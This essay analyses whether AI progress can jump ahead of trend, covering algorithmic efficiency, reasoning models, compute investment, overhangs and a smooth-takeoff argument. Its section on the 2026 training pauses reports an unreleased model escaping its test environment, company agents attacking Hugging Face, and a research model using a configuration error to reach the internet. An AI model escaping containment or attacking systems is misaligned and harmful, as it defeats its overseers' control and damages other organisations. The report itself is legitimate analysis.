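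A better-known example is compute-optimal training, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind worked out in 2022. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any extra compute for a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with a hundred times the compute should use ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text. According to Gundlach and colleagues, this correction reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at the amounts of compute used in 2023, assuming that developers had followed the earlier advice. The saving grows with scale, because the two sets of advice nearly agree at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues tested and diverge at larger ones.

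The transformer made the curve steeper. Suppose the removable part of the loss falls as C^(−a) with an old method and as C^(−b) with a new one. To match the new method's loss, the old method's compute has to grow as the new method's compute to the power b/a. The saving therefore follows

saving ∝ C^(b/a − 1)

where C is the new method's compute. If a and b are equal, the saving is the same at every scale and the curve has only shifted. If b is larger, the saving keeps growing. In Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, compute grows 4.1-fold a year, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by the 63% mentioned earlier. That implies an exponent of about 0.35, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.2.

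Reasoning models gave developers a new way to improve capability by spending more. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Earlier language models got most of their ability from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries difficult problems and gets feedback on its solutions. The model also learns to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, so users can get better answers by paying for more compute during this reasoning. A graph of capability against pre-training compute leaves out the spending on both reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

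### When an old insight looks like new progress

Suppose a developer trains the same kind of transformer as before with a hundred times the compute. Effective compute has grown a hundredfold relative to earlier transformers but about 490-fold relative to LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage over LSTMs has grown almost fivefold. A researcher who used LSTMs as the baseline would record that factor of five as algorithmic progress, even though no one had come up with a new idea.

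The sensible baseline for classifying a jump is the method developers were using just before it. By that rule, the hundredfold run is a resource jump. The switch to transformers in 2017 was a technical jump, and its size is the amount of compute it saved at the budgets of the time. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 77-fold saving, which is about four years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year. In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated only about sevenfold, or nearly two years, though Gundlach and colleagues cite a figure of 60-fold from the same work. None of these estimates makes the transformer a moderate discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense, which would take ten years of progress at once, or a 59,000-fold saving at threefold a year.

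The insight still mattered for later investment. A forecaster in 2017 who knew every future budget but assumed LSTMs would remain the best method would have badly underestimated the models of 2023. The gains also went mainly to developers with large budgets. For a training run of 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have improved efficiency only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law (a doubling of chip density every two years) would have supplied. At 1.3 × 10^22 operations, roughly the 2023 level in their analysis, they estimate a 3,360-fold improvement.

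### Measuring how fast methods improve

The loss on a fixed collection of text is one yardstick for algorithmic efficiency, and it was the one behind the threefold estimate from 2024. Another is performance on benchmarks, but these soon become too easy to distinguish between new models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on a single scale with this formula:

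score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) keeps the score between 0 and 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Many models had been scored on several of the same benchmarks, so the researchers could also compare models that had no benchmark in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method with different units.

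To separate compute from everything else, they then wrote

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the capability gained from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained at several sizes with one recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

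That estimate depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family alone gives fourfold a year, Llama 3.1 gives about twentyfold, and the full range is 1 to 50. Because k stays constant, the formula also treats every insight as a parallel shift. The researchers acknowledge that progress might be faster at larger scales but had too little data to test this.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, gives a much higher estimate. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) draws a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that used training compute most efficiently. The estimate includes post-training, meaning everything developers do to a model after pre-training.

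| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | What a tenfold saving is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Frontier models, many benchmarks | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 1.3 years |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up, 2023–2025, with post-training | 16- to 60-fold | 7 to 10 months |

*Catch-up* progress measures how quickly others can cheaply reach a capability level that someone has already reached. They can often do this through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute. As Epoch AI notes, distillation doesn't help a developer go beyond the best existing models with the same maximum budget. The highest estimates are therefore of limited use for predicting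 jumps at the frontier.

How important better methods appear also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy threshold makes them look unimportant, because older models can reach it with a little more compute. A hard threshold can make almost the whole gain appear to come from better methods, because older models might need an enormous amount of compute to reach it.

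Estimates of efficiency gains from small samples can be absurd. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold improvement in training efficiency a month, or about 240 million-fold a year. A review of this evidence in Epoch AI's newsletter includes a personal best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold.

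### How far ahead o1-preview was

Epoch AI publishes index scores for individual models, which make it possible to measure the jump that came with the first reasoning models. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record in June 2024. Twelve weeks later o1-preview scored 135.8 (135.9 in another edition of the data), a gain of almost six points. How far ahead of the trend that put it depends on the earlier rate of progress:

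| Earlier trend | Points a year | Time the gain would have taken | Lead after subtracting 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Epoch's rate before April 2024 | 8 | 9 months | 6 months |
| Epoch's rate after April 2024 | 15 | 5 months | 2 months |

The longest lead, about 1.6 years in the other edition, is probably exaggerated. GPT-4 was far ahead of other companies' models when it appeared in March 2023, and the next record, almost a year later, was only 0.3 points higher, so a trend that starts with GPT-4 looks slow. The two-month lead is probably too short, because the rate of 15 points a year already includes o1-preview and the models that followed it. Half a year seems the most reasonable of the three, although the rate of eight points a year relies partly on data from before 2023, which Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*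 describes as highly uncertain.

Comparing o1-preview with non-reasoning models gives a similar answer. Epoch's trend line through the record-setting non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises by about six points a year and was at 132.6 in the week of o1-preview's release. The new model scored 3.2 points above the line, which is again about half a year of progress. Its score was still within Epoch's 90% range for the next non-reasoning record, which extended up to 137.7. The uncertainty range for o1-preview's own score is 132.2 to 139.3, so its lead at eight points a year could be anything from almost nothing to eleven months.

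The break became much clearer in December 2024, when the full o1 scored 142.7. That was 8.4 points above the trend line for non-reasoning models, or 1.3 years ahead of it, and well outside the expected range. Since September 2024, the record for reasoning models has risen by about 14 points a year. This faster growth eventually raised the index much more than the initial jump did.

All these leads depend on a point meaning the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the size of a step depends on the designers' assumptions. A different formula for turning benchmark scores into capability could stretch some parts of the index and change how many years each lead represents.

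### Whether reasoning models caused the speed-up of 2024

The faster trend seems to have begun too early for reasoning models to explain all of it. When Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the frontier, the bend fell in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and the slope after it was 1.95 times the slope before. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long those tasks take humans, found a similar acceleration. According to *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, this acceleration began around February or March 2024, and several models on the faster line did not use a chain of thought.

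However, the date of the bend may be misleading, because a continuous line fitted to a sudden jump has to start rising before the jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* (April 2026) compared several kinds of curve by how well they predicted data left out of the fit. Progress had sped up on three of its four measures of capability, and two separate straight lines predicted those three best. This result fits a break at the first reasoning models better than a gradual acceleration in the spring.

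Chance is also hard to rule out. When Ho, Denain and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, it could detect a doubling of speed within two or three months, but it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that contained none. Reasoning models are probably the main cause of the faster trend after September 2024, while the evidence for a separate change in the spring is weaker.

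### A new method and then a bigger budget

The jump to o1 was mainly technical as far as training is concerned. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* related pre-training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's earlier models, and used that relationship to estimate how much more pre-training would have matched the gains from reasoning training. GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed about nine times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. Across several maths and science tests and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times as much, with a central value of about 10. Reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the training compute, so using that extra compute for pre-training instead would have left GPT-4o far short of o1.

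Part of the gain came from using more compute to answer questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and switching on its extended thinking increased its output another 10 to 20 times. Comparing these models, Epoch attributed about half the gain to reasoning training and half to longer thinking. This split assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is simply Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch examined showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning helped little on GeoBench, a test of guessing where a photo was taken.

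Compute for the new method then grew very quickly. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* reports that OpenAI's o3 came out four months after o1 and used ten times as much training compute, which almost certainly means compute for reasoning training. On the capability index, o3 scored 4.4 points above o1, about twice the gain that non-reasoning models would have made in that time.

Such rapid growth was possible because the first reasoning runs were small. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent about $1 million on reinforcement learning for R1, a model that performed about as well as o1. That training used about 6 × 10^23 operations, while the largest AI training runs had passed 10^26. AI companies therefore had an *overhang*, meaning resources that they were not yet using for a task but could quickly apply to it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that raising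 spending on reinforcement learning from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains.

This kind of overhang is temporary. If compute for reasoning training started at R1's level and kept growing tenfold every four months, while compute for the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, reasoning training would catch up in about eleven months. After that, its compute could grow no faster than total training compute. Epoch expected reasoning training to catch up within about a year and thought that progress in reasoning models might then slow. It also warned that companies might run out of suitable problems to train on.

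The capability index had not slowed by September 2026, when Epoch still described the reasoning frontier as rising linearly. Companies may have taken longer than expected to use up the overhang, or new methods and better data may have replaced it as a source of progress, which Epoch had allowed for in its original analysis. Few developers publish how much compute they spend on reasoning training, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

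A forecaster who watches only total training compute can miss improvements like GPT-5's. Each earlier GPT had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations to continue the pattern. It probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier, but scored 12 points higher on the capability index. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI had concentrated on expanding post-training for a smaller model. Much of the improvement probably came from moving compute from pre-training to reasoning and using more of it to answer questions.

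The reasoning jump therefore began as a technical discontinuity, if half a year is enough to count as one, and spending then extended it. A forecaster who knew the 2024 and 2025 budgets in advance could have predicted this second stage only after learning about the first.

### Why insights are harder to forecast than budgets

A large increase in spending leaves evidence in advance, because a company has to raise the money and obtain the chips. A new method may leave no such evidence, and even its inventors may not recognise its value. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an idea whose benefits grow with scale can look modest in a small experiment, and that some ideas might make small models worse. The opposite mistake is also common. Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that looked good at small scale and failed at large scale. Larger budgets can also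 determine when an old idea starts to work. Reasoning training, for example, would probably have been wasted on a model like GPT-2.

One reply is that overall progress can be predictable even if individual insights are not, provided there are enough of them. Suppose efficiency improves threefold a year on average and insights arrive at random. With a hundred equally important insights a year, efficiency improves between 2.7-fold and 3.3-fold in a typical year. If instead one insight arrives every five years on average, each must improve efficiency 243-fold, the equivalent of five years of average progress, to maintain the same pace. About four years in five then bring no progress.

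The history of language models gives each side some support. Ho and colleagues attributed only about 20% of nine years of algorithmic gains (on a logarithmic scale) to the transformer, and progress did not clearly slow after its introduction, as one would expect if most of the gains came from many smaller improvements. Better training data may also be the result of many small improvements. But Gundlach and colleagues attributed 72% of the gains they could reconstruct up to 2023 to the transformer, and they described progress as long periods of refinement separated by rare changes of architecture.

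One large insight can produce a smooth trend in efficiency, because steady growth in compute can spread its benefits over many years. If that happened after 2017, the trend is weak evidence of how often new insights arrive, and efficiency gains would slow if budgets stopped growing. The rate of new insights can also change. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) examined families of algorithms across computer science and found that researchers discovered 23 new families in the 1970s and improved 34% of those already known. Both rates fell in later decades, perhaps because some algorithms were already as good as theory allows or because the easier improvements were gone. AI systems that produce insights could raise the rate again.

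Jumps average out more in broad measures than in single abilities. Reasoning training greatly improved performance in competition mathematics within months, while an index built from dozens of benchmarks rose much less. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested how well a forecaster would have done by extending the trend in frontier capability from the start of September 2024, which they chose as the least favourable date. The forecast for the following year would have been only slightly too low.

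## How far investment in AI can still jump

Spending on AI is better documented than technical insights are. In *AI and Compute*, OpenAI estimated that the compute used to train well-known systems doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012 and about every 3.4 months afterwards, or roughly tenfold a year. (The eightfold annual rate that GPT-3 was compared with earlier comes from spreading the 300,000-fold increase over six full years.) Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold.

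### Where the record breaks

The change in 2012 looks like a real break. A hundredfold increase would have taken 13 years on the old trend but took two on the new one. By 2014 the largest training runs were therefore about eleven years ahead of the old trend, just enough for a moderate discontinuity. Researchers rarely used GPUs for machine learning before 2012, then became willing to pay for many at once. But money was only part of the cause. OpenAI says that adding chips to a single run brought little benefit until about 2016, when new training methods raised the limit. It also warns that its figures for the older systems could be wrong by a factor of ten. That equals more than six years of growth on the old trend, so AI Impacts might not call the break robust.

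Nothing similar happened in later training runs. GPT-4 used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3 and came out 2.8 years later, so compute grew about 4.5-fold a year. Grok 4 used about 24 times as much as GPT-4 and came out 28 months later, so compute grew about 3.9-fold a year.

The best candidate for a jump in AI investment since 2012 is the rush for chips in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added worldwide each year grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023 and then grew about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If both would otherwise have grown at those later rates in 2023, new capacity reached its 2023 level about a year early and Nvidia's sales about 1.6 years early. The leads would be longer if growth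 before the boom was slower than those rates.

Capital spending is growing steeply in 2026, but it has not broken from its earlier trend. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the October plans of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at a combined $720–740 billion for the year. The same companies spent about $250 billion in 2024 and, by the Financial Times's count, about $410 billion in 2025. Their spending grew by 64% in 2025 and is growing by about 78% in 2026. At the 2025 growth rate, it would have reached the 2026 level only two months later. Most of the upward revisions to the 2026 plans came before the summer. The planned total was $640 billion or more in January and $720–745 billion in July, then slipped slightly in October because Microsoft's outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

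A single company can still depart from the pattern. SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, plans to invest $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. If SpaceX carries out the plan, its spending will more than triple in a year, compared with the 70% increase it would see if it grew at Nvidia's recent rate.

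### Shah's estimate, then and now

In 2020 Shah roughly calculated how large a jump in AI investment could be. He imagined that the United States had been running a huge AI project for five years and would finish it the next day. The project would have cost about $1 trillion, ten thousand times as much as the largest existing projects, which cost about $100 million. At the pace in *AI and Compute*, that jump equals slightly under four years of progress (13.3 doublings at 3.4 months each). At fivefold annual growth, it equals 5.7 years. Both are too small to count as a moderate discontinuity.

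The comparison favored the state project because it compared five years of that project's spending with the cost of one ordinary project. Spending of $200 billion a year is a 2,000-fold jump from $100 million, equal to 4.7 years of growth at fivefold a year.

Present budgets leave much less room for such a jump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Shah's project, at $200 billion a year, would have only four times OpenAI's compute budget. To repeat his ten-thousandfold jump from OpenAI's budget, a government would have to spend $500 trillion, several times the world's annual output.

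Counting chips is a fairer way to find the ceiling than comparing the project with the $730 billion of capital spending. That money pays for data centres that serve customers, rank advertisements and run other companies' software for years, and only a small part of it goes into any one model. Epoch AI measures computing capacity in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, and the world had about 16 million in operation. If all 16 million had worked on a single model for 100 days at 40% of full speed, the run would have used about 5.5 × 10^28 operations, or 110 times as many as Grok 4.

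| Comparison | Size of jump | Years ahead at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Shah's project against a $100 million project, 2020 | 10,000-fold | 5.7 |
| The same, per year of spending | 2,000-fold | 4.7 |
| $200 billion a year against OpenAI's 2026 compute budget | 4-fold | 0.9 |
| The world's AI chips against OpenAI's share, end of 2025 | 7- to 10-fold | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| One run on all the world's AI chips against Grok 4 | 110-fold | 2.4 |

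The last figure allows for the half-year that had passed since Grok 4. No government could reach this upper bound, since it would have to take over chips in many countries and switch off every AI service that runs on them. OpenAI alone could have made about a tenth of that jump. On the same assumptions, its 1.7 million H100s could have carried out a training run twelve times the size of Grok 4's if it had stopped using them for customers and experiments.

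World spending on AI grows more slowly than the largest training runs, but it also has little room to jump. At 70% annual growth, spending would have to jump about 200-fold to land ten years ahead of its trend. Epoch AI expects spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output, so a 200-fold jump would require nearly twice what the world produces in a year.

### An AI Manhattan Project

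In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) made a more careful estimate for Epoch AI. They assumed that the American government pools the private sector's AI chips and spends the same share of national output as the Manhattan Project did at its peak (0.4%, or about $122 billion a year) or as the Apollo programme did at its peak (0.8%, or about $244 billion a year).

Berg and Ho estimated the size of the run in two ways. Three years of spending at $244 billion, with chips getting 30% cheaper each year, would pay for a run of about 1.2 × 10^29 operations. Extending the trend in Nvidia's sales to American customers gives the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for about 3 × 10^29 operations. They settled on 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2027, which is about 500 times the largest run when they wrote and two years ahead of schedule.

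They get a two-year lead by assuming that training compute would otherwise grow fourfold a year. At that rate, a 500-fold increase would take 4.5 years, while the project would take 2.5 years. If compute grew fivefold a year instead, the lead would fall to 1.4 years.

Half of the acceleration would need no extra money. Berg and Ho calculate that pooling the country's chips under one organisation would give the largest project four or five times as much compute, putting it about a year ahead of the trend. The spending turned out to be close to what Nvidia's customers were going to spend anyway.

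Since then, private companies have overtaken much of the plan. The four largest spenders' budgets for 2026 are three times the Apollo-sized budget. Berg and Ho's project would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City's average demand, and OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts. OpenAI will spread its power across many sites and purposes, so a government could still carry out a larger single training run by concentrating electricity on it, although it has less and less to add to what companies already spend.

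### Chips, power and building time

Money buys a jump only if the chips and the electricity exist. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* lists how long a developer has to wait at each level of spending:

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
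| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a leading chip factory built | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase adds roughly a year of waiting, which reduces any lead over the trend. If the trend is fivefold growth a year, a tenfold jump equals 1.4 years of growth, so a developer who orders a data centre ten times larger and waits two years for it will have fallen behind the trend.

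xAI showed that determined builders can work faster by finishing its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is normal. Berg and Ho argue that electricity would not delay a national project for long, because utilities already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027 and the government could use emergency powers to give the project priority. They worry more about research steps that must be done in sequence. Developers usually test a training recipe at several intermediate sizes before a huge run, and more money shortens those tests only a little. A war over Taiwan, where most of the best chips are made, might both prompt such a project and cut off its chip supply.

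In 2020, Kokotajlo objected to Shah that nobody seemed to have checked whether a government was already running a secret project of this kind. Such a project would now be difficult to hide, because it would need gigawatts of power and millions of chips from very few manufacturers. Epoch AI has even estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest.

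Outsiders know much less about how a company uses its chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 at 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because Google does not publish how it divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. A company could move chips from one use to another without building anything, and nobody outside would see it. Such a shift is the kind of investment jump that could still come as a surprise, but the chip counts above limit it to roughly tenfold for a single company.

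### Overhangs

Chips that a company could redirect in this way are an overhang, like the one that let reasoning training grow so quickly. *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) described a "computing overhang" that would arise if the software for human-level AI proved much harder than the hardware. By the time someone found the software, computers would be so cheap and plentiful that developers could run enormous numbers of copies at once. Bostrom made a similar argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). In these accounts, a technical insight lets developers use the overhang, and the resources available determine how large the jump is.

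In 2020, Jones's *Are We in an AI Overhang?* applied the idea to spending. He thought companies could already build systems orders of magnitude more powerful than any that existed, and that GPT-3 would prompt Google, Facebook and others to start projects a hundred times larger within months.

He was right that the resources existed. In 2018 OpenAI had estimated that the largest training runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware of all kinds. But the first model to use close to a hundred times GPT-3's compute was GPT-4, which OpenAI released almost three years later. The fivefold trend would have reached that level at about the same time.

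According to Epoch AI, investors don't know what a much larger model will earn, so they look at the returns on each step before paying for the next. When OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers did not believe he was serious. The GATE model, which leaves out most of this caution, implies that the world should already be investing $25 trillion in AI, a result Epoch AI itself calls dubious.

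The spending overhang has shrunk greatly since 2018. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion, and total AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year. Total investment is now about 30 times the cost of one large project, down from well over 100,000 times.

Some people oppose pausing AI development because chips would pile up during the pause and developers would leap ahead once it ended. Suppose every developer stops training large models for a year while the world's stock of AI chips triples. The first run afterwards could use three times the compute of the last one before the pause, and the public would see a large step. But without the pause, training compute would have grown fivefold, so the new run would still be about four months behind the trend. Developers could catch up by giving the run a larger share of their chips, but they would also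 have missed a year of experiments with new methods. A pause puts progress ahead of the old trend only if the stored resources grow faster during the pause than training compute did before it.

Critics of the overhang argument add that chips would accumulate more slowly during a pause in training. Demand from AI companies pays for new chip factories and has led to plans to reopen the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. If training stopped for several years, investors would probably fund fewer chip factories and power plants. The effect of a short pause is harder to predict, because developers would still need chips to run the models they already sell.

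### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026, so it is possible to look at what happened to the chips. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, and to early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic said, also in August, that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

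OpenAI paused frontier training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October after tightening security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that, before restarting, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments.

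Companies kept building up hardware throughout the pauses. The four largest spenders invested over $210 billion between July and September, 22% more than in the previous quarter, and Microsoft's small cut in investment for the year was unrelated to the pauses. Chips do keep accumulating during a pause in training, at least for a few weeks, which is the assumption behind the overhang argument.

The amounts of compute involved were too small to cause a later jump. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it rises by about 5% in 11 days and 6% in two weeks. By mid-November Epoch AI was testing a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, but nobody could isolate the effect of a 5% difference in compute in a release that also includes months of other work. These cases also involved single companies that knew they would soon start again, so they are weak evidence about a pause of several years that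 covered everyone, in which investors would have time to cancel their orders.

### If spending stops growing

Investment could also fall below its trend. Leading developers have been increasing their compute faster than the world's total has grown, partly by taking chips that others would have used. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's stock triples, a 20% share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply. To keep quadrupling it every year, total AI investment would then have to more than double every year from about $1 trillion, which Epoch AI thinks is possible only if AI greatly speeds up the whole economy.

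Some other sources of growth may run out sooner. Epoch AI finds that training time for leading models has grown by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer could instead start later with better chips and methods. The trend reaches that limit around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. Once runs stop getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold unless developers used more chips to compensate.

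The supply of text is another limit. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that models that use only a small part of the network for each token need far more text than older designs. A run of 4 × 10^27 operations might need 400 trillion tokens, while the unfiltered Common Crawl, a huge public copy of the web, held about 240 trillion before 2023. Developers can repeat the same text about five times without losing much, which postpones the problem for some years.

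The evidence on whether financing will limit AI investment is mixed. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found that nearly $50 billion of debt was funding a building programme that Anthropic had announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders accepted the risk largely because Broadcom and Google, which profit from the sale and use of the chips, promised to cover part of any losses. Epoch AI concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the next limit on AI compute.

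In October, Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in market value in one day after reporting slower advertising growth while keeping its spending plans, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent $45 billion more in the third quarter than their businesses brought in, after a surplus of $36 billion a year earlier. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre owners could invest up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, which would leave them about $163 billion short of cash. Companies can borrow that much if lenders stay confident, but investment could quickly stop growing if they don't.

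A slowdown in compute would probably slow the search for better methods too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the length of task that AI can complete half the time. In their model it depends on effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency improves through experiments, which also need compute, and new ideas get harder to find as it rises. In the long run, efficiency then grows at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of the total,

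growth of task length = c × growth of total research compute

where c is a constant and both growth rates are logarithmic. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of task length, and a doubling time of seven months becomes fourteen.

Whitfill and colleagues combined this with OpenAI's projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Tasks that take a person a month would become feasible for AI in 2033 instead of 2029. If AI has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. These dates may be too late, because since early 2024 the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled faster than every seven months. That acceleration is also some evidence against the formula, since growth in training compute did not speed up to match. The model also assumes that compute, and never the supply of researchers, limits the discovery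 of new methods.

Forecasts of a compute slowdown have a poor record so far. In 2022 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, expected the growth of computing power to slow and researchers to turn to more specialised methods, but training compute kept growing about fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that present trends can continue to the end of the decade. However, Epoch AI's analysis of lead times puts a trillion-dollar cluster at about 2035, five years later than simple extrapolation would. The case for a slowdown is stronger now than in 2022, because AI investment has become a noticeable share of the world economy and cannot keep multiplying for long.

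The compute available for AI would keep growing even if spending on chips suddenly stopped growing. Suppose the total computing power of the world's AI chips has just tripled in a year, and companies then keep spending the same amount each year while the computing power a dollar buys rises 30% annually. Ignoring worn-out chips, the total still grows 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.6-fold in the second. By AI Impacts' measure, the first year would leave the world about five months behind the old trend. The world could fall several years behind that quickly only if someone destroyed chips or forbade their use.

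A long slowdown would also put a later jump in investment further ahead of the trend. If spending grew by only 20% a year for long enough to set a new trend, a sixfold jump would equal ten years of growth. Starting from $1 trillion, that jump would cost about 6% of world output, which a group of rich countries could raise in an emergency.

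## The argument from smooth investment to smooth takeoff

If spending on AI has little room left to jump, takeoff may be smooth. Shah argued something close to this in the comments under Sempere's post on fifty technologies. Sempere uploaded the data for the post on 10 October 2020, in *Added techprior database*, so the exchange probably happened that month or soon after.

Shah started from the premise that any jump along a known scaling law, such as GPT-3's, must come from investment. He argued that forecasters can model investment and see that a leap is unlikely. He believed AlphaGo's jump also came from investment, although DeepMind's own tests suggest otherwise.

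Kokotajlo replied that several of the jumps AI Impacts found had also come from investment. Shah had not denied this. He thought that if investment had caused some of the past jumps, and investment in AI was not going to jump, then AI should jump less often than other technologies had.

That inference is sound, but it justifies only a small adjustment. Spending alone explains between one and three of AI Impacts' ten large jumps. Sempere starts with a 10% chance that a technology ever makes such a jump, and removing those cases lowers the estimate to between 7% and 9%. The discoveries and threshold effects behind most of the other jumps could still happen in a field with steady budgets.

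Shah's argument has four steps:

1. Progress in AI comes mostly from putting more resources into methods with known returns.
2. A leap in progress would therefore need a leap in resources.
3. Resources for AI will not leap, at least in the near future.
4. A large discontinuity in AI is therefore unlikely.

### How the argument stands in 2026

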